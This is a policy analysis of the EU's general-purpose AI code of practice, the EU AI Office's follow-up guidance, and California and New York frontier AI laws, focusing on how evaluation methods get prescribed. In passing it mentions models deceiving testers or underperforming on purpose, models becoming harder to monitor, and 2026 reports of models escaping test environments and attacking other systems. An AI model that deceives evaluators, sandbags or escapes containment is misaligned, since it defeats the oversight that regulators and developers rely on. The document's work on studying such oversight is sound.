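Only one of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, deals with systemic risk. Its full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The first of the chapter's ten commitments is a management rule, under which a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The signatory gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and reassesses the framework at least once a year after releasing a model.

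Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. For each risk it defines *systemic risk tiers*, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. It may develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

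That last requirement is an outcome rule, but the company sets the limit. It must justify its tiers to the AI Office, but the chapter contains no figure to compare them with. The company must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and it may do so in words. One of the chapter's examples is a qualitative score such as "moderate".

The company has less freedom over what the tiers measure. They must be "defined in terms of model capabilities". A company may add risk estimates or *propensities* (what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), but for the four listed risks it can't replace capabilities with another kind of criterion. A developer with a trustworthy estimate of the yearly probability of a catastrophe would still have to define capability tiers. Koessler and colleagues had recommended in a 2024 paper that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds.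 One of those colleagues, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the group that drafted the chapter. Capability tiers depend on tests, so the chapter also needs rules about testing.

### The evaluation methods

Measure 3.2 of the chapter requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" and lists examples of methods. These include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, practical tasks, simulations and red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. The list also includes more specialised methods. Human uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. "Model organisms" are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait in order to study it. Proxy evaluations stand in for tests that would need classified material.

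These are named evaluations in the broad sense, because each is a type of study that a developer can point to in the code. But they are only examples, and a developer may use another method if it suits the model and the risk.

Measure 3.2 makes one practice compulsory, "open-ended testing", which means exploring a model without a fixed list of tasks to find unexpected behaviour. This fits awkwardly with the "standardised protocols" in Article 55, because a company can't fully standardise a search for the unexpected. The requirement should also make it harder for the industry to settle on one fixed set of tests.

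Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to have *internal validity* (accurate results within the test setting), *external validity* (results that are a good guide to behaviour outside it) and *reproducibility*. Elicitation must be at least state-of-the-art and must reduce the risk that testers draw out too little of what the model can do, and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by underperforming on purpose. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and give the model the kind of tools it will have in use. These are also outcome rules, but they set a demanding standard for the test rather than for the model's safety, and they leave the choice of technique open.

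Other parts of the appendix come closer to instructions. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

Qualified external evaluators must also test the model, with two exemptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have completed the code's full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. It must also show that the new model scores no higher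 than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. A developer that wants this exemption therefore has to run benchmarks, which Measure 3.2 lists only as an example. A new flagship model will seldom qualify, because developers usually sell it as more capable than earlier models.

The other exemption applies when a developer has searched early and still failed to find a qualified evaluator. The chapter gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't have to wait for an evaluator to become available.

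Before releasing a model, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify the release and include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, a description of how the developer scored each evaluation and elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The main provisions fall into the three kinds of rule as follows:

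| Provision | Requirement | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, on risk | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | Outcome, with no stated limit |
| Article 55, on evaluation | "standardised protocols and tools", adversarial testing | Method |
| Measures 1.1 to 1.3 | Write, follow and update a "state-of-the-art" framework | Management |
| Measure 3.2, on choice of method | Methods "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk" | Management |
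| Measure 3.2, on exploration | "open-ended testing" | Method |
| Measure 4.1 | Tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" | Management, with a prescribed type of measure |
| Measure 4.2 | Proceed only if risks are "determined to be acceptable" | Outcome, with a limit the company sets |
| Measure 5.1 | Safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Outcome |
| Appendix 3.2 | "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" | Outcome, for the test itself |
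| Appendix 3.5 | Testing by "independent external evaluators" | Method, with two exemptions |
| Measure 7.3 | Report results and sample outputs | Method |

### Clauses that widen or narrow the choice

The phrase "at least state-of-the-art" appears throughout the chapter. The glossary defines *best practice* as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at a given time, and the *state of the art* as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Because the forefront moves, a company cannot rely on an old test indefinitely. It must update its Model Report if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, and the chapter's examples include a material improvement in evaluation methods. The FAA, by contrast, lets manufacturers keep using an older software process for new projects.

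But somebody has to decide where the forefront is, and an official will naturally look at what the leading companies do. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the systemic risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. If four or five of these adopt the same kind of study, a company that omits it will have to explain why, even though the code lists the study only as an example. A recital allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk, but hardly any test could do that for rare catastrophes.

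Another recital recognises developers who show "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are also more efficient. It is weaker than an equivalence clause, which accepts another method if it is shown to be at least as good. The recital recognises that the developer's innovation advances the state of the art and merits "consideration for wider adoption", but does not provide that the developer has complied. As a recital, it also mainly guides how people interpret the commitments.

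The code does have a working equivalence clause for cybersecurity. Appendix 4 pairs each security objective with a listed measure. To prevent unauthorised access to stored model parameters, for instance, a company should encrypt them with at least 256-bit security. Under Measure 6.2, a company that departs from a listed measure must use alternatives that "achieve the respective mitigation objectives", and it explains in its Model Report how they do so. The code also has a small safe harbour for company governance. Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for risk, is "presumed to be fulfilled" if the company adopts a structure the code describes, with a board-level committee, a risk officer independent of product development and an internal audit function.

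Neither device applies to evaluations. This may matter little for the methods in Measure 3.2, which are examples that a developer can depart from without permission. It matters more for open-ended testing and external evaluation, which are compulsory. If a developer has a better way of finding unexpected behaviour, no clause lets it offer that method as a substitute.

Under the recital on interpretation, signatories agree to read every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. This should help a developer whose unusual method serves that purpose well. But signatories also agree to interpret the chapter "in accordance with any AI Office guidance" on the Act, so the AI Office could give "state of the art" a much more specific meaning without anyone amending the code.

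### How the drafts changed

Work on the code began in July 2024. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. They produced three drafts before the final version, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

The Act envisaged a more measurable code than the one that was adopted. Under Article 56, codes should contain commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate", and participants should report their results against those indicators. Earlier drafts included such indicators, but the drafters dropped them in the third, and the final safety chapter has none. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives 30 March 2025 as the deadline for participants' comments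 on the third draft.

It is unclear whether this gave developers more choice in practice. A performance indicator can easily become a prescribed test, since every developer has to produce the same number in the same way. But without indicators, officials have no common measure of whether a company's process works and must rely more on the company's own evaluations and on comparisons with its competitors.

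The drafters removed other detail as well. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the drafters had "stripped back" what a risk framework should contain and given general principles more weight. The firm suggested that the Commission might be hoping for a "market-led consensus". If so, cutting text from the code could produce more drift, because companies would look to one another for the missing detail, and whatever they settled on would be harder to challenge than a written clause. The politics also favoured a shorter text. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), observed that the code arrived after the Commission had turned towards cutting red tape and increasing competitiveness.

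The chairs and vice-chairs did not think the final text was enough on its own. In a statement published with it, and included on the Future of Life Institute page, they called for regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to keep issuing guidance "on how to comply in light of new developments". The European Commission has since committed the AI Office to a review at least every two years. That is much more frequent than the revision of aviation's software standard, but two years is still a long time in AI. Between reviews, the AI Office would have to keep the code current through guidance, which gives it considerable influence over methods.

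The chairs also doubted that the Office had the staff for this work. They backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and recommended a separate team to follow technical developments, which was "nobody's job" at the time. A short-staffed regulator has reason to prefer evidence in a form it already knows, even if the code permits other forms.

### Replacing a listed evaluation with a new one

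Suppose a developer that has signed the code wants to find out whether its model would deceive the people supervising it. One of the listed methods is simulation, in which the developer puts the model in a staged situation and records what it does. But models can often tell a test from real use, so the developer has built an interpretability method that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activations, and it would like to stop running simulations.

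The chapter permits this in principle. It defines a model evaluation as "a systemic risk assessment technique", which is broad enough to cover the new method, and its definition of "appropriate" includes "more innovative" methods that go beyond the state of the art. The developer doesn't need advance approval, as an applicant in aviation normally would, but it does need to make a convincing case on several points.

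External validity will probably be the hardest to show. The developer must demonstrate that the internal signal is a good guide to what the model does in real use. It might train model organisms to deceive and check that the method catches them, but a sceptic could reply that deception trained into a model may look different inside from deception that arises by itself. The developer might also compare the signal with the model's behaviour in simulations. It would then have to keep running the old evaluation for some time to justify dropping it, and explain why the simulation was at fault wherever the two disagreed.

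The risk tiers are another obstacle, because the tiers for loss of control must be defined in terms of capabilities and a deception detector measures a propensity. The detector could therefore supplement a capability test but not replace it. The rule on elicitation also fits the detector poorly, since the rule's examples, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, are all ways of getting a model to perform. A developer could argue that reading activations serves the same purpose, and the recital on interpretation would support that argument, but the AI Office might disagree.

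Unless an exemption applies, external evaluators must test for the same risk. They need not use the developer's method, but if they use simulations, the AI Office will receive simulation results even if the developer used the new method instead. A developer that wants them to check the new method must find people who understand it and give them access to the model's activations. The Model Report must still contain samples of inputs and outputs, which may reveal little about a method whose evidence comes from inside the model. The developer must also still carry out adversarial and open-ended testing.

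On paper, little of this burden falls only on the unusual method. A developer that runs simulations must also show that they are valid, reproducible and state-of-the-art. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a justification for a method they rely on, whether it is best practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative. But a developer using a listed method can write that justification more easily, because it can cite the code's own list and its competitors' reports, while a developer using an unusual method has to start from its own experiments. Whether this meets the third condition for drift, that departing from the usual method is burdensome whatever its merit, depends on how much proof the AI Office demands from each developer.

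Staying outside the code would not help a developer that wants to use a new method. The developer would then have to show "alternative adequate means" of meeting Article 55 itself, including the duty to use "standardised protocols and tools", and a method just invented by one laboratory would not be standardised. The code's safety chapter largely replaces that requirement with scientific rigour and the state of the art, so on this point the voluntary code leaves more room for new methods than the statute does.

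### Too prescriptive or too loose

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that industry groups doubted whether the code was workable, while some members of the European Parliament objected to late removals and to weaker provisions on risk assessment. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Meta was the most notable company that had declined to sign as of January 2026, and the main Chinese developers had not signed either.

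The text gives some support to the complaint that the code is too prescriptive. A signatory must bring in outside testers, give them access to its models, and send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The European Commission replies that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies meet those they already have. This is legally correct, but a company that does not sign still has to persuade the same regulator that it complies, with less certainty about what the regulator will accept.

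The members of Parliament also have a point, because two developers could run identical tests on equally capable models, get identical scores and make opposite decisions about release. Both could be following the code if each had justified its own tiers. A company could meet a demanding standard for tests and still choose a lenient limit that its model falls below.

Both criticisms can be right, because the code is specific about testing but vague about how much risk is acceptable. An official can quickly check whether outside evaluators had enough time and whether the report contains the required samples. To decide that a company has set its risk tiers too high, the official would need a standard for acceptable risk, which neither the Act nor the code provides. Unless the AI Office sets one, its inspectors are likely to spend most of their effort on the tests.

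## What the EU AI Office has added through questions, workshops and published interpretations

The AI Office has begun to specify what the code's vaguer words, such as "appropriate" and "qualified", mean. Companies have had more reason to care about its interpretation since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By early December the Office had become much more specific about who should test a model and what those testers should be able to see, but it had published far less about which tests they should run.

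### Binding rules for the Commission's own evaluations

The European Commission's *Article 92* page shows that the AI Act required the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for its own evaluations of models. The Commission adopted them on 20 July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. This regulation is binding, unlike the workshops and studies described below.

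The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The regulation adds a list of what the Commission may ask for, including the model's weights (its stored parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. This access may equal or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting on a draft in April, welcomed provisions of this kind as "meaningful clarifications".

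The regulation doesn't name a specific test. The Commission must specify the access it wants in each case, and the developer must not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. This may slow the drift toward required methods a little, because a developer can't easily adopt tests it can't see, at least until formal proceedings give it access to the Commission's file.

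In urgent cases, the regulation also lets the Commission act before it opens proceedings. The Commission may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it provisionally finds that the developer has broken the rules.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

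Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She didn't name the recipients but said the Commission had left out some developers it was already in close contact with. Companies must by law supply information that the Commission formally requests. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it.

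None of the questions Virkkunen described prescribes a test, but asking how much access external evaluators get seems to assume that a company uses them. Article 55 doesn't mention external evaluators. Companies agree to use them by signing the code, but a company that hasn't signed might learn from the question that the Commission expects it to use them too.

Mätzler's account suggests the same. He writes that the Office expects developers to have signed the code, or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". But a company that hasn't signed doesn't have to follow the chapters, so if Mätzler is right about the Office's view, the code has become the standard even for companies that rejected it. This inference rests on one practitioner's phrase, though, and he may have been writing loosely.

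### A scoring system for external evaluators

The code requires "qualified" external evaluators but gives no scale of qualification, and the Office has begun to build one. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators engaged by developers should be. The Office selected 20 organisations, 19 of which attended the online meeting on 15 July, and published a report on 21 October.

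The page that presents the report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, describes the aim as "developing and communicating (parts of) a system for scoring external evaluators". The Office wants evaluators to be qualified, with expertise in the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and skill in evaluating systemic risk. It also wants them to be independent, meaning free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clarifications and also suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence.

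The report is not binding and expresses the Office's "current views", which may change as the field develops. But the Office also decides whether developers comply. It calls the involvement of external evaluators "a key element" of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and cites the paragraph of Article 55 that contains the Act's broad duty to do both. The duty to achieve a result therefore now comes with an expectation about who takes part in the testing, and perhaps soon with a score for those evaluators.

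Scoring evaluators could indirectly favour some tests, even though it doesn't prescribe any. When choosing workshop participants, the Office looked for experience of "in-depth evaluations", and gave red-teaming, uplift studies and white-box evaluations (which examine a model's internal workings) as examples. If the scoring system rewards experience in a similar way, organisations that already run well-known kinds of study will score higher than a new group with an unfamiliar method. Developers that want a high-scoring evaluator will then tend to get a familiar study. But white-box evaluation is a broad and fast-moving category, so rewarding experience of it would still leave room for new methods.

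Strict scoring could also backfire, because the code has an exemption for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. Each time the Office raises the standard, fewer organisations qualify, and the exemption becomes easier to use.

Evaluators can also use international guidance that deals more directly with how to test. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced that a network of such institutes, including the EU's representatives, had agreed on best practices. These cover how to select benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable between evaluations, and improve elicitation step by step. They are not legally binding, and they let evaluators choose the benchmark.

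### Studies that interpret the code

On 28 October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the code's Commitment 8. The commitment concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

The study covers how companies should interpret the commitment and what they should prioritise. It interprets the text much as a court would, looking first at the ordinary meaning of the words, then at the surrounding text and related law, and then at the purpose. It also considers proportionality and the principle that a provision should have practical effect. It then compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure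 8.1.

The checklist clearly shows how a general commitment becomes more detailed, although it covers company structure and does not specify any evaluation, and a study does not change anyone's legal duties. Measure 8.1 already describes a structure that is presumed adequate under the code, and the checklist adds items for judging whether a company has allocated responsibility properly. It is debatable whether a study published by the Commission counts as the AI Office guidance that signatories agreed to follow in interpreting the chapter, but compliance officers may use the list before that is settled.

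The Commission's Joint Research Centre came closer to naming tests when it published *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an outside expert's study of how to decide which models have systemic risk. The study recommends combining a capability trigger with safety benchmarks, and running the more expensive safety evaluations only on models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. It discusses specific benchmarks, including AI Luminate, which covers 12 kinds of hazard and keeps some prompts private to prevent gaming, and Meta's CyberSecEval for cybersecurity.

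Vanschoren was writing about classification, which comes before any question of compliance with Article 55, and the editors warn readers not to take the recommendations as the Commission's position. So the document with the most specific tests has almost no official weight, and the binding regulation doesn't specify which tests to use. A developer could ignore AI Luminate today without any obvious legal risk.

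### How "appropriate" access acquired levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. As an example of how little time evaluators can get, the paper notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

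Their paper, from January 2026, first separates three things that the word covers. One is access to the model itself. Another is information about it, such as its training data and the company's own test results. The third is time, which can range from none before release to more than 20 business days. They then combine these into three access levels and match each to a term in the code's definition of "appropriate":

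| Level | Access to the model | Information | Term in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: limited access to internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A significant jump in capabilities |
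| AL3 | White-box: full access, including activations and the ability to fine-tune | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues present the levels as descriptive and expect the standards to change. The levels have no official status. But with a table like this, a company can write "AL2" in a report where it would otherwise have to explain why its arrangements suit the risk.

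The levels are convenient, but they bundle together model access, information and time, which the paper otherwise treats as separate. If an evaluator gets full access to a model's activations for three weeks but learns little about its training data, no level fits, although for some questions this might be the best arrangement available. Companies could also settle for the lowest level, AL1. The code mentions access to activations where appropriate, but a company that allows outsiders only to send prompts could cite AL1 as "best practice".

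Defining evaluators' access restricts methods differently from naming a benchmark. An evaluator with black-box access can't use a method that looks for deception in a model's activations, however good the method is. Deeper access gives evaluators more methods to choose from, though it leaves the developer less discretion over what to disclose. Detailed rules on access may therefore be among the less harmful kinds of specification, provided nobody treats one level of access as enough for every purpose.

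### The workshop on embedded evaluations

In November the Office took up "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get still deeper, employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on the 27th, announced an online workshop on the subject for January 2027.

The call asks what qualifications these evaluators would need beyond those discussed in July, and whether public "qualification tiers" should play any role, perhaps with the Office doing the grading. It asks again what access "could be appropriate", and its examples include models used only inside the company, deployment logs, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how long access should last, who should settle disputes over scope, and when a developer may redact or delay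 what evaluators publish.

Nobody has to act on these questions, but this call comes closer than anything else the Office has published since August to singling out one way of assessing risk. The workshop's stated aim is to gather expert opinion on "state-of-the-art embedded evaluations", and "state of the art" is also the standard the code uses. If the Office later concludes that embedding is the state of the art for some risk, a signatory that uses ordinary external testing will have to explain why, even though the code's text won't have changed.

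Participants will also shape the agenda, because the Office will select them based on their proposals and combine the submissions into one document for the discussion. It particularly wants to hear from people who have carried out embedded evaluations or published proposals for them. These people know the most about the subject, but few of them are likely to think embedding is a bad idea.

The call cites the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, as an example of what a proposal could cover. Under its conditions, an evaluation organisation should not belong to a frontier developer, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Developers should also embed several organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ.

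The forum also has a more detailed standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't address an evaluator's fear of losing future access. The July regulation is stricter on at least one of these points for experts the Commission itself appoints, because the Commission must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The January workshop may also discuss cooling-off periods. If the Office instead adopted AEF-1 unchanged, companies could meet an official test of independence with evaluators who, on Bak-Coleman's account, are not very independent.

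### The argument that the Office specifies too little

Others think the Office still leaves far too much to developers. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies make value judgements that pass for technical decisions, and that the code doesn't require them to disclose that these are value judgements.

One example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. During capability tests, the model sometimes refused a dangerous task, so OpenAI could not tell whether it was able to do it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, choosing to risk overstating the model's abilities rather than missing one. Martino Lena finds this defensible, but points out that nothing in the card shows it was a choice rather than a technical necessity. OpenAI also reported in the card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway,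 relying mainly on the model's alignment, and stated that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. OpenAI could not have determined whether the existing loss was acceptable through better measurement alone.

Martino Lena doesn't want regulators to set fixed safety standards, an approach the article calls "overly optimistic" given how fast the technology is developing. Lena proposes that the EU AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which developers make judgements about safety, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Developers would use the taxonomy to record each decision and the principles behind it. They would still be free to make their own decisions, but the Office could compare developers and challenge their reasons. The taxonomy would be introduced in the next revision of the code, whose first review is due by July 2027 if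 the two-year review period runs from publication.

This is an attractive answer to the worry about prescribed methods, since it asks for reasons and leaves the methods alone.

It would probably be less neutral in practice. Martino Lena expects the Office to look for "consistent outliers", so if four developers count refusals as successes and the fifth doesn't, the fifth will have to defend its approach, whatever its merits. The Office is already drafting a similar form for another part of the Act, an official template on fundamental rights that certain users of high-risk AI systems will have to complete (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Still, pressure to explain an unusual choice is milder than pressure to run a particular test, and the public would at least learn that developers had a choice.

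The same newsletter describes an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who see verification as the main gap. They complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. The Office would need more staff for that. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, had already noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October.

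### Questions after real incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. In October, the Commission sent both companies requests for information, which included questions from a panel of independent scientists that advises on enforcement. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to account for every case in which a model breached containment, state whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices. Uuk's November newsletter adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which was one of Martino Lena's examples.

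*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed what the Act covers.

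These cases differ from most of the Office's work because something observable went wrong, so officials don't have to infer the danger from a benchmark. Yet according to Bloomberg's sources, the possible charge is that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, which concerns how they worked. That focus makes sense because a single break-in doesn't prove that a company's precautions were inadequate, and Article 55 doesn't require companies to prevent every incident. To find a breach, the Commission would probably have to explain what an adequate assessment would have included, and other developers would have good reason to add those items to their own procedures.

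## California and New York: from reasonable care to published safety frameworks

The EU's code lets a developer set its own risk limit but makes it justify that limit to a regulator. California has tried two other approaches. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters and left courts to decide whether they had. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is now nearly identical to SB 53. None of these texts names a benchmark or a type of capability study, so any pressure to use particular tests must come from elsewhere.

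### How SB 1047 gave "reasonable" a meaning

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of an early version of the bill, pointed out that Californians were already liable for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care. Jurors can judge whether a driver was careless because they know how people drive, but few know how a careful company tests a frontier model. The bill's drafters therefore had to decide where the standard for careful testing would come from.

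The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. It prohibited a developer from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This was an outcome rule, but unlike aviation rules, it did not give a number for acceptable risk.

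In June 2024, the safety standard in California's SB 1047 was to be defined mainly by tests and auditors. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer's safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would pose no unreasonable risk, and identify "specific tests that would be sufficient" to provide that assurance. The developer could choose the tests, but the wording implied that sufficient tests existed. From 2028, the developer would have needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. The committee's version also provided for model jury instructions.

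By August, when the bill passed, legislators had removed the certificate, the Division and the jury instructions. "Reasonable assurance" had become "reasonable care", and the developer had to identify "a testing procedure" instead of sufficient tests. The final text gave "reasonable" a meaning in other ways:

- A court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. It would also consider whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive.
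- Developers had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from several bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the US AI Safety Institute.
- From 2027 a state agency would issue yearly guidance, including "more specific components of, or requirements under," the developers' duties. It would also write binding rules for a compulsory annual audit. Both had to be consistent, at a minimum, with guidance from the two federal bodies.

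The comparison with other developers would probably have narrowed the choice of methods the most. Suppose that four of five leading developers run human uplift studies for biological weapons, and the fifth uses a method it believes is better. After a disaster, the state's lawyer would ask why the fifth company had not run the same study as the others. The company could still win, because the bill allowed for a "superior" protocol, but it would have to prove superiority to a court that already knew about the disaster. A company that had run the usual study could simply point out that its competitors did the same. Because of this unequal burden of proof, the result would be drift rather than mere agreement on a good test.

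Federal guidance would also have had more force than its voluntary status suggests. Developers only had to consider it, but the audit rules had to be at least as strict as the guidance, so a company that ignored it risked problems at its next audit. California would thus have tied its standard of care to a federal body whose priorities it did not control. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the AI Safety Institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as safety became less prominent in American policy language.

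The bill's supporters didn't see this borrowing as a problem. The Assembly committee argued that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. That is a fair answer to a complaint about cost, but it also implies that, at least at first, "reasonable" would have meant roughly what the leading companies were doing.

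The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed the bill. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, later called the bill "heavy-handed". New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the first version of the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators would struggle to satisfy both objections with a duty of care, because companies can't tell what they must do until "reasonable" is defined, and legislators who define it start to prescribe methods.

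### What SB 53 makes a developer write down

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which emphasised transparency. The resulting law, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects:

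1. incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices"
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
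6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing risks from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight

SB 53 doesn't specify which standards a company should incorporate, what thresholds it should set or how it should test for them. But like the EU code, it assumes that companies will judge a model's danger by its capabilities.

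With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no such evaluators may simply report that. CSIS found that legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Illinois has since enacted such a requirement in a similar law.

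SB 53 lets a company substitute federal rules for state ones only for incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A company that declares that it will follow the designated document then counts as complying with the state's reporting duty, and it breaks state law if it doesn't meet the federal standard. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that chose to follow it. The clause doesn't cover frameworks or evaluations, so a company could not replace its framework with a federal testing protocol.

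### The RAISE Act after its rewrite

New York adopted almost the same text, but only after amending its original law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, largely to match California's wording, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. She signed the amendments in March 2026. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, quotes her calling the result a "unified benchmark" for the two states.

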